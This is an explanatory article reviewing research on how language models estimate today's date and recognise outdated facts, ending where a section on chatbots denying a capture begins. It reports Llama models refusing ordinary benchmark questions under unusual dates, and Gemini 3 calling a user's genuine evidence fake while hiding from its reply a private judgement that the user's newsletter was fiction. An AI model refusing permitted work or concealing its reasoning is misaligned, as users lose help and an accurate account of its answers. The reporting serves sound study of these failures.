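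Suppose a model's knowledge becomes sparse after November 2024. It could estimate that its cutoff was four months later, in March 2025, and that it was released 11 months after that, in February 2026. Allowing for half a year of use, it would estimate that today's date is in August 2026.

This could easily be wrong by most of a year. Jia's seven corrections have a standard deviation of 3.4 months and the three release gaps one of 7. A random moment in a year of use adds about 3.5. If the three errors are independent, together they come to:

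$$\sqrt{3.4^2 + 7^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 8.5 \text{ months}$$

On a normal curve centred on the end of August 2026, that gives a 51% chance that the year is 2026, a 32% chance that it is later and a 17% chance that it is earlier. A sensible answer would be "probably 2026, but it could well be 2027". The largest uncertainty is in the release gap, which is based on only three models. The period of use may also be too short, since people can run open models indefinitely. For example, Zahran and colleagues ran their tests in 2026 on models from 2024 and 2025.

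Clues in the conversation can narrow the range of possible dates. If the port authority's page is dated October 2026, the model can rule out anything earlier, but the page may be old, so today's date could be much later.

### The year a model implies and the year it states

The simplest thing to measure is which year a model treats as the present when it isn't told the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the year implied by a model's verb tenses with the year it gives when asked.

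The implied year is the first year from 1950 to 2050 for which the model, given the words "In [year] there", assigns a higher total probability to "is", "are" and "will" than to "was" and "were". The stated year is the average of the model's answers to the ten direct prompts.

Across 13 base models (models without post-training), the implied year was on average about ten months from the training cutoff. The perplexity method that Cheng and colleagues used on Wikipedia articles was off by an average of 2.7 years on the same models. When the prompt also included a month, the implied date was off by an average of nine months. One OLMo 2 model, whose implied date was January 2029, accounted for more than half of the total error. The other twelve were off by less than five months on average.

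The implied year seems to come from the verb tenses writers use with each year. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often tenses and years appeared together in samples of OLMo 2's training data. Depending on the counting method, data from the first stage of pretraining implied that the present was 2017 or 2020, and data from the second stage implied 2023 or 2024. The models' implied years also moved later, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

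The implied year is close to when the training data ends, so it is a poor estimate of today's date. It also doesn't reflect a general sense of the present. When the researchers replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense even though those games took place after the models' training data ended. The models had apparently linked tenses to year numbers but not to events.

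A model only learns which year to state during post-training. To find out what determines that year, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the first step of post-training on the smaller OLMo 2 model with altered examples. After they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave the same year each time, but that year was 2021 instead of 2023. In eight other versions, they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount. The model trained on examples shifted by 200 years gave the year as 2223, and the other seven were also within a year of their targets. Learning to follow instructions seems to make the answer consistent, while the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

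### Looking for the two years inside the model

The researchers then looked for a direction in the larger OLMo 2 model's activations that controlled its choice of tense. They ran the model on two prompts with different years, such as 1960 and 2040, and copied the activations' position along that direction from one run into the other. If the direction carried the information the model used to choose a tense, the tense should match the year in the prompt they copied from.

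They found such a direction in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. Copying along a random direction gave the expected tense only 14% of the time, which is how often both years called for the same tense anyway. In several early layers, the swap also worked over 90% of the time when the copied number came from an arithmetic expression, such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is". The model apparently treats anything that looks like a year the same way at first, and separates real years from other numbers later.

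To study the stated year, van Adrichem and colleagues switched off parts of the model's computation, five layers at a time, and measured how much its answer changed. The parts that mattered differed across four similar prompts about the date, including "What is the current year?" and "Current year:". The largest effects were often at the first token, even when that token had nothing to do with time. They conclude that the model has no consistent mechanism for stating the year and that the two years rely on different mechanisms.

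Some of that contrast comes from the tasks themselves. The tense prompt contains a year and "What is the current year?" doesn't, so the two could hardly depend on the same tokens. Attempts to change them give stronger evidence that they are separate.

### Trying to move both years

The easiest way to update a model is through its system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. van Adrichem and colleagues first fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 model with the line "The current year is 2023" in its prompts, to teach it to use such a line. They then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 in place of 2023. The year the model stated matched the prompt in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the year it implied matched in only 1.7%. For a version that was not trained to use the line, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

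They also tested the models trained on shifted years, along with two ways of editing a model's parameters directly. One edit changed a single association, the year that follows "The current year is". The other changed the tense that goes with each of many different years. The table gives the stated year and then the implied year after each attempt:

| Target | Year in system prompt | Training on shifted years | Edit to stated year | Edit to implied year |
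|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed the year it targeted and had little effect on the other, as expected if the model stores the two separately. Training on shifted years moved the implied year only part of the way toward the target, and for distant targets it stayed near 2020. The link between years and tenses appears throughout an enormous amount of pretraining text, so a comparatively small set of later examples doesn't easily override it.

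The 1.7% figure makes the problem look worse than it is in practice, because it counts only exact matches and most of the targets were decades or centuries away. A model with data up to 2023 needs to move its implied year forward by only a few years, and the system prompt did bring the implied year to 2029 when that was the target.

Larger models also did better, though not reliably. With a year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the right year every time, but the 27B model implied it 53.3% of the time and the 9B model only 1.1%. Unusually, Gemma 3 4B implied the right year more often (39.9%) than it stated it (23.1%). The study measured only tenses and stated years, so it doesn't show whether implying the wrong year makes a model's answers to other questions worse.

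### A date line the user doesn't see

Many models get a date automatically. A chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the model's input, often adds a line such as "Today Date: 14 Jul 2026" before the user's first message. Zahran and colleagues tested how this line affects answers to questions unrelated to the date.

They tested six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). Each model answered 96 questions per benchmark. A model gave identical answers when the date and settings stayed the same, so any change in its answers had to come from the date.

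Changing the date from one random day in 2024 to 2026 to another switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the overall score changed by a median of 2.3 percentage points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as processing 8 questions at once instead of 32 (4.2%). Much of the effect may therefore have little to do with time, since almost any small disturbance can change a borderline answer.

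In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of noise when they gave nine open models every date in 2024. The biggest gap between a model's best and worst date was 14.4 points, for gpt-oss-120B on GSM8K, though two typical days would differ by much less. No date helped models in general. On multiple-choice tests, a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, which is what chance would produce. Scores also varied for a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, by up to 4% within a week on one test. The researchers had left its system prompt empty, but OpenAI adds the date on its own servers.

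### Dates that make a model refuse

Zahran and colleagues then looked for the worst dates. They searched about 3.7 million day, month and year combinations, from the year 0 to 9999, for the ones that most changed a model's output. Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Their largest losses were:

| Model | Benchmark | Date in prompt | Usual score | Points lost |
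|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 69.8% | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 67.7% | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 87.5% | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 70.8% | 36.5 |

Each test had 96 questions, so the study could have missed smaller losses in the other four models. The largest drop among them was 15.6 points, for gpt-oss-20B on IFEval, mostly because the model got stuck in loops and never finished its answers.

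The Llama models mostly refused to answer. When given a date in 3846, Llama 3.1 got 36 MMLU questions wrong that it had got right before, and 33 of those responses contained a refusal. Some replies said that the model's knowledge ended in December 2023. The knowledge was mostly still there. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead of having Llama 3.2 write a reply, the 1941 date lowered its MMLU score by 5.2 points rather than 18.8.

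Llama's template prints its knowledge cutoff, December 2023, directly above the date. A date in 1941 is therefore earlier than the stated cutoff, which might explain the refusals. To test this, Zahran and colleagues changed the stated cutoff to 1900, so that the dates came after it. The loss disappeared on MMLU and fell to 5.2 points on IFEval.

Although that looks like sensible reasoning about two contradictory dates, the model must partly be reacting to the particular string of tokens. Changing the cutoff to the year 3000 also removed 40% to 61% of the loss, even though 1941 and 1963 still came before it. For Llama 3.1, 17 January 3846 severely hurt performance while 14 July 3846 did no harm. No reasonable inference about the calendar would explain that difference.

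No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a significant loss compared with the normal date, but the results of safety tests can still depend on the date. Zahran and colleagues took 786 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from Llama 3.2 on one date and found that 15% to 32% failed on other plausible dates. The prompts had been chosen because they worked, so some failures were to be expected after any change.

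The date line can also be wrong. Llama 3.1's template uses 26 July 2024 unless somebody supplies another date. The researchers found the same default in the records of a public leaderboard that tested Llama 3.2 two months later. A model that relied completely on this line would be confidently wrong about the date, and a user could not easily find out why.

### Using the date

Repeating the date is easier than working out what follows from it. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested the second ability using a reform in Vietnam. On July 1, 2025, the country cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all its districts and merged or renamed almost all its wards and communes. The commune of Hòa Hiệp, for example, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now part of Ho Chi Minh City.

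Phan and Nguyen first tested whether 67 models knew about the reform by asking them for the current provinces of places like Hòa Hiệp, with the words "after the 2025 reorganisation" in the question. Twenty models got at least half right. Fourteen of those 20 had learned the new provinces but usually gave the old ones when the question had no hint of a date, naming only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month brought six models to 100%.

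The researchers then put the same date in different places. With a date in the system prompt and no reasoning before the answer, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. Reasoning helped, but the position of the date mattered more. The table shows how often models that reasoned gave only the old province, for 80 communes and wards:

| Model | "Today is" in system prompt | "As of" in question |
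|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 70–78% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70–78% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29–49% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 29–49% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | At most 10% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5.5's zero slightly overstates its performance. With the date in the system prompt, the model named both provinces in 96% of cases and put the old one first, so software that kept only the first name would store an outdated address.

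Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may tell the model what the present is, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. The two dates are also worded differently ("today is" and "as of"), but position has an effect of its own. With reasoning off, moving the same "today is" sentence into the question reduced outdated answers for six of eight models, by 14 to 76 points.

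The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Phan and Nguyen planned these comparisons after seeing their first results and ran most of them once. In the runs they repeated, totals varied by up to 10 points, and adding "you are a helpful assistant" changed individual results by as much as 45 points.

A more basic objection is that the questions named districts that no longer exist. Someone who asks about Xuyên Mộc district might want the old province, which would make the "outdated" answer correct. To check, the researchers asked about wards by their new names, without mentioning a district or a date. For names that had also existed before the reform, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 now put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers. Their earlier answers had apparently followed the wording of the question. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still gave the old province 82% of the time, so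 the objection doesn't explain its errors.

Giving models a tool for looking up the current date didn't help much. With reasoning off, five of the six models never used it. GPT-6 Luna used it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time. Most of Luna's outdated answers disappeared, leaving 29%, only when it could reason and was told to use the tool.

A date line can still have a large effect, as it does on Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta. With its normal template, the model named only the new province for 55% of the places. That share fell to 9% without the part of the template that gives the model's cutoff and today's date. With a date before the reform, 99% of the model's answers named only the old province.

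Including a date in a question can also make a model change answers that were still correct. When the question included a recent date, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 became 18 to 21 points less accurate on places whose province hadn't changed. They wrongly placed some of these in neighbouring provinces.

### Office-holders, ages and "the latest"

Models may handle changes of office-holder better than redrawn maps. Phan and Nguyen cite a study by Hossain and colleagues that tested four base models on such changes. In only 4.1% to 10.3% of changes, the models rated the earlier office-holder as more likely even though they could still recall the later one. Putting a date before the text restored the later name in 61% to 81% of those cases. These figures suggest that a model that had learned of both Reuter and Lind would usually name Lind, and that a date would often correct it when it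 didn't.

Words such as "latest" cause more trouble, at least for small models. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics, without giving a date. The base models gave an answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave a current answer to 25%. They were therefore out of date even relative to their own training data, and knowing today's date would not fix that by itself.

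None of these tests covers people's ages or software versions. Ages should be easier, since a model that knows a birth date and today's date only has to subtract. A model that knows it is December 2026 can't work out from the date alone which version of a program came out in November, but it should be less willing to call the last version it knows "the latest".

A model may answer a question about the present correctly while relying on a wrong date. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a model that correctly said that Cheoyongmu, a Korean dance, is on UNESCO's heritage list. The model dated the listing to December 2011 instead of November 2009, an error that a test that checked only the answer would have missed.

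Models also struggle to put events in order, even when they don't need to know today's date. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on how pairs of events in a story related in time. The best, a DeepSeek model, was right 45.2% of the time, while answering "before" every time would have scored 60.7%. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the models sometimes identified the rarer relations, which a constant answer of "before" would always miss.

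Search tools give a model fresh information, but they bring in more dates that it can mistake for today's. For *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 320 questions in Chinese with phrases like "yesterday" and "the past 7 days". A program visited the relevant website during each test to get the correct answer for that moment. The search agents tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, and the best were right about 46% of the time.

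Problems with finding information caused 45% of the errors, and agents often relied on the previews in search results without opening the page. Although most of that shortfall wasn't about dates, Zhou and colleagues also found a recurring error that they call temporal confusion. One question asked for the average temperature over the past three days in the city that had hosted a particular summit in 2025. The agent first had to look up the summit, which brought an old date into its context. In cases like this, agents sometimes treated that date as the present and counted back from it.

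## Can a model tell that a fact has gone out of date?

A model can give an outdated answer for two reasons. Suppose Jonas Reuter chaired the port authority when the training data ended, and Marta Lind replaced him six months later. The model's parameters contain no record of this change, so the model can only estimate how likely a change is. But if Lind replaced him a year before the data ended, the model may have learned both names and still answer "Reuter". The puzzle in that case is why the model doesn't use the newer fact it has learned.

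### The chance that something has changed

When the change comes after the cutoff, a simple formula gives a first estimate. If a post changes hands on average $\rho$ times a year, and $\Delta t$ is the number of years since the cutoff, the chance of at least one change is:

$$s = 1 - \exp(-\rho\,\Delta t)$$

Over a very short time $\delta$, the chance of no change is about $1 - \rho\delta$, where $\rho$ is what statisticians call the hazard rate. Multiplying these chances over the whole period gives $\exp(-\rho\,\Delta t)$, the chance of no change at all. Subtracting that from 1 gives $s$.

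A port authority that has had two new chairs in eight years has a $\rho$ of 0.25. The table compares it with posts that change hands more and less often:

| Average time between changes | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 28% | 63% | 86% |
| 4 years (the port authority) | 12% | 31% | 53% |
| 20 years | 2% | 7% | 14% |

So 18 months after its cutoff, a model should give Reuter about a 69% chance of still being chair, however often his name appeared in training. If the model has to guess today's date, a typical error of 8.5 months would change that estimate to 82% if the guess is too early or 58% if it is too late.

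The formula assumes a steady rate of turnover, which is wrong for many posts. A chair who began a fixed four-year term just before the cutoff will probably still hold the post 18 months later, but one whose term was about to end may well have left.

### Knowing which answers change

To use a formula like this, a model has to know roughly how often a kind of fact changes. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models whether the answers to questions would stay the same over time. Most of the questions came from users of a chat assistant, and linguists had labelled them. The two best models, versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, had F1 scores of about 0.87, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.64 for random guessing.

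Knowing that an answer can change hardly affects how sure the models are of it. On a balanced set of 400 questions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and whether the answer changes over time was only 0.17 to 0.35. So a model may recognise, when asked, that port authorities replace their chairs, and still be almost as sure of the chair's name as of a fact that never changes.

Some facts change on a known date, so a model doesn't need to estimate when they will go out of date. Pletenev and colleagues give the example of an older question set that lists Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics. They give Milan as the correct answer for 2025, but that answer also went out of date when the games took place in February 2026. A model that knew when the games were due and today's date could work out that the answer had changed.

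### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a sign in models' activations that a fact has gone out of date. They used Wikidata, a public database that records who held a post and when, to build 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, such as "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" The facts covered heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners.

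The researchers tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They labelled a fact about who holds a post "drifted" for a model if the holder in April 2026 was different from the holder at the model's cutoff. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the model's activations at the start of its answer, and tested the probe on facts it had not been trained on.

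A probe could score well by relying on the year in the question, since questions about later years more often concern a fact that has changed. The researchers therefore kept only questions about years after each model's cutoff. That lowered the AUROC by 0.09 on average, to between 0.80 and 0.93.

Confidence-based methods, including probes trained to detect correct or uncertain answers, averaged only 0.49 to 0.56. Models can give outdated answers with high confidence. Of the answers that named someone who had left before the cutoff, 31% were given with more confidence than the model's median correct answer.

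Those methods were never meant to detect change, though, and only the new probe had trained on the "drifted" labels. The hazard formula is a better rival. Elbadry and colleagues worked out $\rho$ for each fact from the number of changes Wikidata recorded before the cutoff. They compared the two methods on the 92% of questions where there had been at least one:

| Kind of fact | Hazard formula (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
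|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Sports coach | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Chair | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owner | 0.652 | 0.808 |
| All together | 0.709 | 0.905 |

The formula beat all the confidence methods without using the model. It gives a score of zero to every fact with no earlier change recorded in Wikidata, so it can't rank those facts, while the probe still reached 0.777 on them.

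### Checking one answer in five

A company could use such scores to decide which answers to look up. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by checking the 20% of answers with the highest scores and replacing them with the correct answer from Wikidata. The share of outdated answers this caught depended on the score:

- The drift probe caught 63%.
- The hazard formula caught 49%.
- Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, caught 45%.
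- A probe trained to detect correct answers caught 29%.
- Random checks caught 20%.

In a second simulation, which left out invented names, the drift probe caught 66% of outdated answers. None of nine existing methods for deciding when to look something up caught more than 34% on average. In both simulations the lookup always succeeded, so a real search system would do worse.

The hazard formula is more practical for many users because it needs only a record of past changes and works with models whose activations outsiders can't read. It takes almost no computation, though its 49% is well short of the probe's 63%.

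The simulation's figures for overall accuracy are harder to trust. Accuracy reached 76.5% with the probe and 71.7% with random checks, which implies that the models were right about 65% of the time before any checks. But by the paper's own counts, no model named the correct holder for more than about a quarter of the 3,511 questions, so the accuracy figures probably measure something else.

### What the probe could be detecting

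Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the models "encode whether their knowledge is likely out-of-date". This can't mean that the models contain a record of what changed, because the labels depend on events up to April 2026, and a model whose training data ended in June 2024 has no information about a coach leaving in 2025.

The model's activations can contain clues that a coach is likely to leave, for example that the club replaces its coach nearly every season or that the current coach has already stayed unusually long. The researchers trained the probe on labels from after the cutoff, which taught it how these clues relate to later events. On this reading, the probe is a better hazard formula because it can use everything the model learned about the club instead of a single count.

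It is less clear that the probe needs the model for this. A forecast based on the election calendar and how long each person had held office might also beat the simple formula. Elbadry and colleagues did not test such a forecast, or a classifier that used only the words of the question. A similar check on the WikiMIA passages showed that a classifier could tell "seen" from "unseen" text without a language model.

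Outdated Wikidata entries could also have influenced the result. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, so a post may appear unchanged just because nobody has updated the entry. A probe could then gain some accuracy by detecting which organisations are prominent enough to have well-kept entries.

Elbadry and colleagues showed that the signal depends on the model by giving pairs of models the same questions about jobs whose holder changed between the two models' cutoffs. For example, if a club replaced its coach in early 2023, that fact had drifted for Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022, but not for Mistral 7B, whose cutoff was a year later. On such questions, Llama 2 had the higher drift score 99.8% of the time. In every pair, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score at least 97.5% of the time.

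But each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. Llama 2's probe was trained to give high scores to facts that changed in 2023, and Mistral's to give them low scores, so the scores could differ in this way even if the two models' activations carried the same information. The largest comparison also seems to have included facts the probes were trained on, because its 985 questions outnumber those in the fifth of the data that the researchers held out for testing. A stronger test would apply one probe to the same model before and after further training on newer text.

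Other results suggest that the probe learned something fairly general. When the researchers extended the data to 18 kinds of fact and tested the probe on a kind it had not trained on, the AUROC still averaged 0.82. Removing words about time from the questions lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88. The AUROC was higher for facts whose holders appeared most often near dates in a large collection of web text (0.945) than for those whose holders appeared least often (0.782). This is consistent with the models having learned from dated text how often the holders of posts change.

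The researchers labelled a fact "drifted" whether or not the model had ever learned the answer, and in many cases it had not. On drifted facts, Llama 2 named a former holder 355 times and someone with no record of holding the post 864 times. For the Qwen model, the counts were 37 and 226. The probe therefore mostly predicts which posts have a new holder, and only sometimes detects that the model has learned an outdated answer.

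A second probe comes closer to detecting stale beliefs. It separated answers that named an earlier holder from invented or mistaken names with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This could be useful, since an outdated name was at least once correct. But the probe may be responding to familiarity, because a real former prime minister is usually more familiar to a model than an invented one. The result for Qwen also rests on only 18 outdated answers.

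There is no evidence yet that models use this information when they answer, although probes can read it from their activations. Elbadry and colleagues removed one direction from the activations, the average difference between outdated and correct answers about heads of government. This changed none of Llama 2's answers and at most 9% of those from three other models. The drift probe uses a different direction, which they did not try removing.

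### When the model has learned both answers

In that study, 454 of the 850 outdated answers named someone who had left *before* the model's cutoff. When asked who would be coaching Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, for example, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left the club well before the model's training data ended. The model had a chance to learn about a successor, so the hazard formula, which counts only the time since the cutoff, doesn't explain the error.

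In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 occasions between 2010 and 2024 when one national leader, chief executive, chairperson or sports coach replaced another. They asked four open base models who held each post, first without a date and then "as of" a date in the newer holder's term. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the two names rather than having the models write an answer.

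A case counted as a conflict if the model preferred the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it did. The new name also had to have a probability of at least about 5% per token in the dated question, which excluded names the model had barely learned. Between 28% and 66% of the changes met that threshold, depending on the model, and 4.1% to 10.3% of those were conflicts.

Although these percentages are low, every model preferred the old name for 53% to 54% of the 8,746 changes. In Llama 3.1, which had the most conflicts, the dated question reversed about 640 of roughly 4,700 preferences for the old name. In the remaining cases, the model still preferred the old name, presumably often because it had learned little about the new one.

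Hossain and colleagues then tried other ways of getting the newer name in the conflict cases. Just putting a date before the question worked in 61% to 81% of them. That range overstates how often a date would correct an outdated answer, because the researchers had selected these cases for responding to a date. Asking for the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15% to 42%. One possible reason is that Reuter is also described as the "current" chair on a page from 2019, so the word doesn't indicate the newer name as a recent year does.

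To find where the date has its effect, they ran each model on the question with and without the date, then copied the last token's activations from the dated run into the undated run, one layer at a time. At the most effective layer, this changed the model's preferred name in 72% to 85% of conflicts. That layer was in the upper part of the network in every model, and in Llama 3.1 it was the final layer. In these upper layers, the last token's activations largely determine the next word, so copying them partly just transfers an answer the model has already reached.

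In a second, more informative intervention, the researchers averaged the shift in activations that a date causes and added it to the undated runs. The models then favored the newer name in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% after a random shift of the same size. The kind of shift therefore matters, although for Mistral the difference was only 29% to 24%. The success of random shifts suggests that many of the original preferences were weak.

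Conflicts in the three larger models were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, as one would expect if long-serving holders appear on more pages than their recent successors. But of the 1,287 changes that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four, so a list of one model's outdated answers would be little help in identifying another's.

Facts within one model can be out of date by different amounts. In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, some of OLMo 2's answers were current at its 2023 cutoff, while others dated from before 2008. A warning that an answer is "correct as of 2023" would be false for many of its answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that an old document in the context can also make a model revert to an outdated fact.

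### Why one probe works and the other doesn't

Hossain and colleagues also trained a probe to find the conflicts. On posts it had not trained on, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, close to guessing. At the main threshold, it caught 3% to 23% of the conflicts. Elbadry and colleagues had reached an AUROC of at least 0.80 with models of similar size, including the same generation of Llama.

The results are compatible because the probes had to detect different things. One port authority might replace its chair every year, while another has had the same chair for two decades. Knowing how often each authority appoints a new chair helps a great deal in predicting which chair has changed since the cutoff. Elbadry's probe could use any trace of that information in the activations.

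Suppose two authorities both changed their chairs before the cutoff, and the model has learned both new names but still prefers the old name for one authority. How often the posts change hands is a poor guide to which one. Every fact in Hossain's data had changed, so the probe had to find the 2% to 7% of test cases where the model had learned the newer name but preferred the older one. The question contained no date, and the probe used activations from before the answer, when the model might not yet have recalled the newer name.

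The second probe also had much less training data, with 123 to 399 conflicts per model. Its test data contained 32 to 87. A better detector may therefore be possible, but for now a more dependable way to find a conflict is to ask the question with and without a date and see whether the answer changes.

### Superseded medical advice

Outdated answers matter more when someone acts on them. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a newer clinical guideline differs from an older one. Each question gave the year of the newer guideline. The options were its recommendation, the outdated recommendation, two other plausible but wrong ones, and "I don't know". The table shows how often three OpenAI models chose each, leaving out invalid replies:

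| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong advice | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

When GPT-5 chose wrong advice, it chose the outdated recommendation 84% of the time, even though other wrong options outnumbered outdated ones two to one.

GPT-4o abstained far more often than GPT-5, but it seems to have withheld current and outdated answers at nearly the same rate. Among answers that matched either version of the guideline, 14% of GPT-4o's matched the outdated one, compared with 18% of GPT-5's.

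Accuracy also fell gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping sharply at each model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text. The chance that a model's medical knowledge is out of date therefore starts rising well before its cutoff.

The models did even worse when the question named the year of an older guideline. Their accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what it was for the current version. So they don't reliably connect a recommendation with the years when it applied, and adding a date to the question is less likely to help with guidelines than with office-holders. Some of the questions may be flawed, because language models extracted the differences between guidelines and wrote the questions from them.

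### Would a model warn the user?

People rarely ask a chatbot whether its answer might be out of date, so they need a model that says, "Jonas Reuter, but that may have changed," without being asked. No published test seems to measure directly how often current models do this, and the closest ones either encourage or discourage such caveats.

The benchmark by Qian and colleagues encourages disclaimers by giving the model the option, with every value, to say it doesn't know, and GPT-5 disclaimed nearly everything after its cutoff. The medical test also included "I don't know" as an option, but GPT-5 chose it for only one question in forty. Both results show how a model behaves when it is explicitly given the option to express doubt.

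Phan and Nguyen tested newer models, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on Vietnam's 2025 provincial reform. Each question ended with an instruction to give only the name and not explain, which discouraged warnings. When a model answered with the old province, users had no sign that the answer was outdated, but the model might have mentioned the reform if it had been free to add a sentence.

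Some models mentioned the change without being asked. The researchers reread a sample of answers that named the old province first. All four from Claude Opus 4.8 were long explanations that ended with the new province. Such corrections are the closest thing in these tests to a spontaneous warning.

A model also seems more likely to bring up a change when the question is directly about it. When asked which province now covers the area of an abolished one, GPT-6, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the right successor for all 29 abolished provinces, with no date or mention of the reform. But when the question was about a commune or ward and the abolished province was only part of the address, Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone for only 41 of 80 places.

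This is worrying for longer answers, which may rely on an old fact without stating it. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model can base a health recommendation on medical knowledge that has recently gone out of date. A reader might notice an old name and check it, but would see no sign that the recommendation rests on a superseded guideline.

A good test of spontaneous warnings must include facts that haven't changed, because otherwise a model could pass by adding the same caveat to every answer. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are outdated. A caveat on all 100 flags those 10 but also puts 90 correct answers in doubt, and users will soon stop reading it. If the model instead flagged only the 20 answers with the highest drift scores, and the probe did as well as in the simulation, about six of those answers would be outdated and the other 14 warnings would be needless.

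## What does a model do when new information contradicts what it learned?

A model with a search tool can look for information newer than its training text. If a page it finds contradicts what it learned, the model can reject a true report because nothing like it appeared in training, or abandon a correct answer because the page is false or years old.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google announced Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025). Andrej Karpathy had early access to the model, and the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account. When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, it replied that he must be trying to trick it. When he gave it articles and images from 2025, it called them fakes. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and cited tiny details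 in image search results as signs of forgery.

Karpathy then realised he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right.

He thought he might have been using an early version with an out-of-date system prompt. The model's training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. If his guess and that report are both correct, the prompt and the training data agreed, and only the user and his documents contradicted them.

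The same thing happened to people whose prompt had the right date, so a wrong prompt can't be the whole explanation. The review also quotes Alice Blair, who asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. The model's reasoning treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because that date seemed to be in the future. The reasoning also expressed doubt that GPT-5 existed, though it had already been released. The reply contained the edits Blair had asked for, with no sign of this reasoning.

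An earlier Gemini had made a similar mistake. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, it apologised and withdrew the explanation, but its reply still treated the year as 2024, describing April 3, 2025 as "only about a year from now".

### Chatbots that denied Maduro's capture

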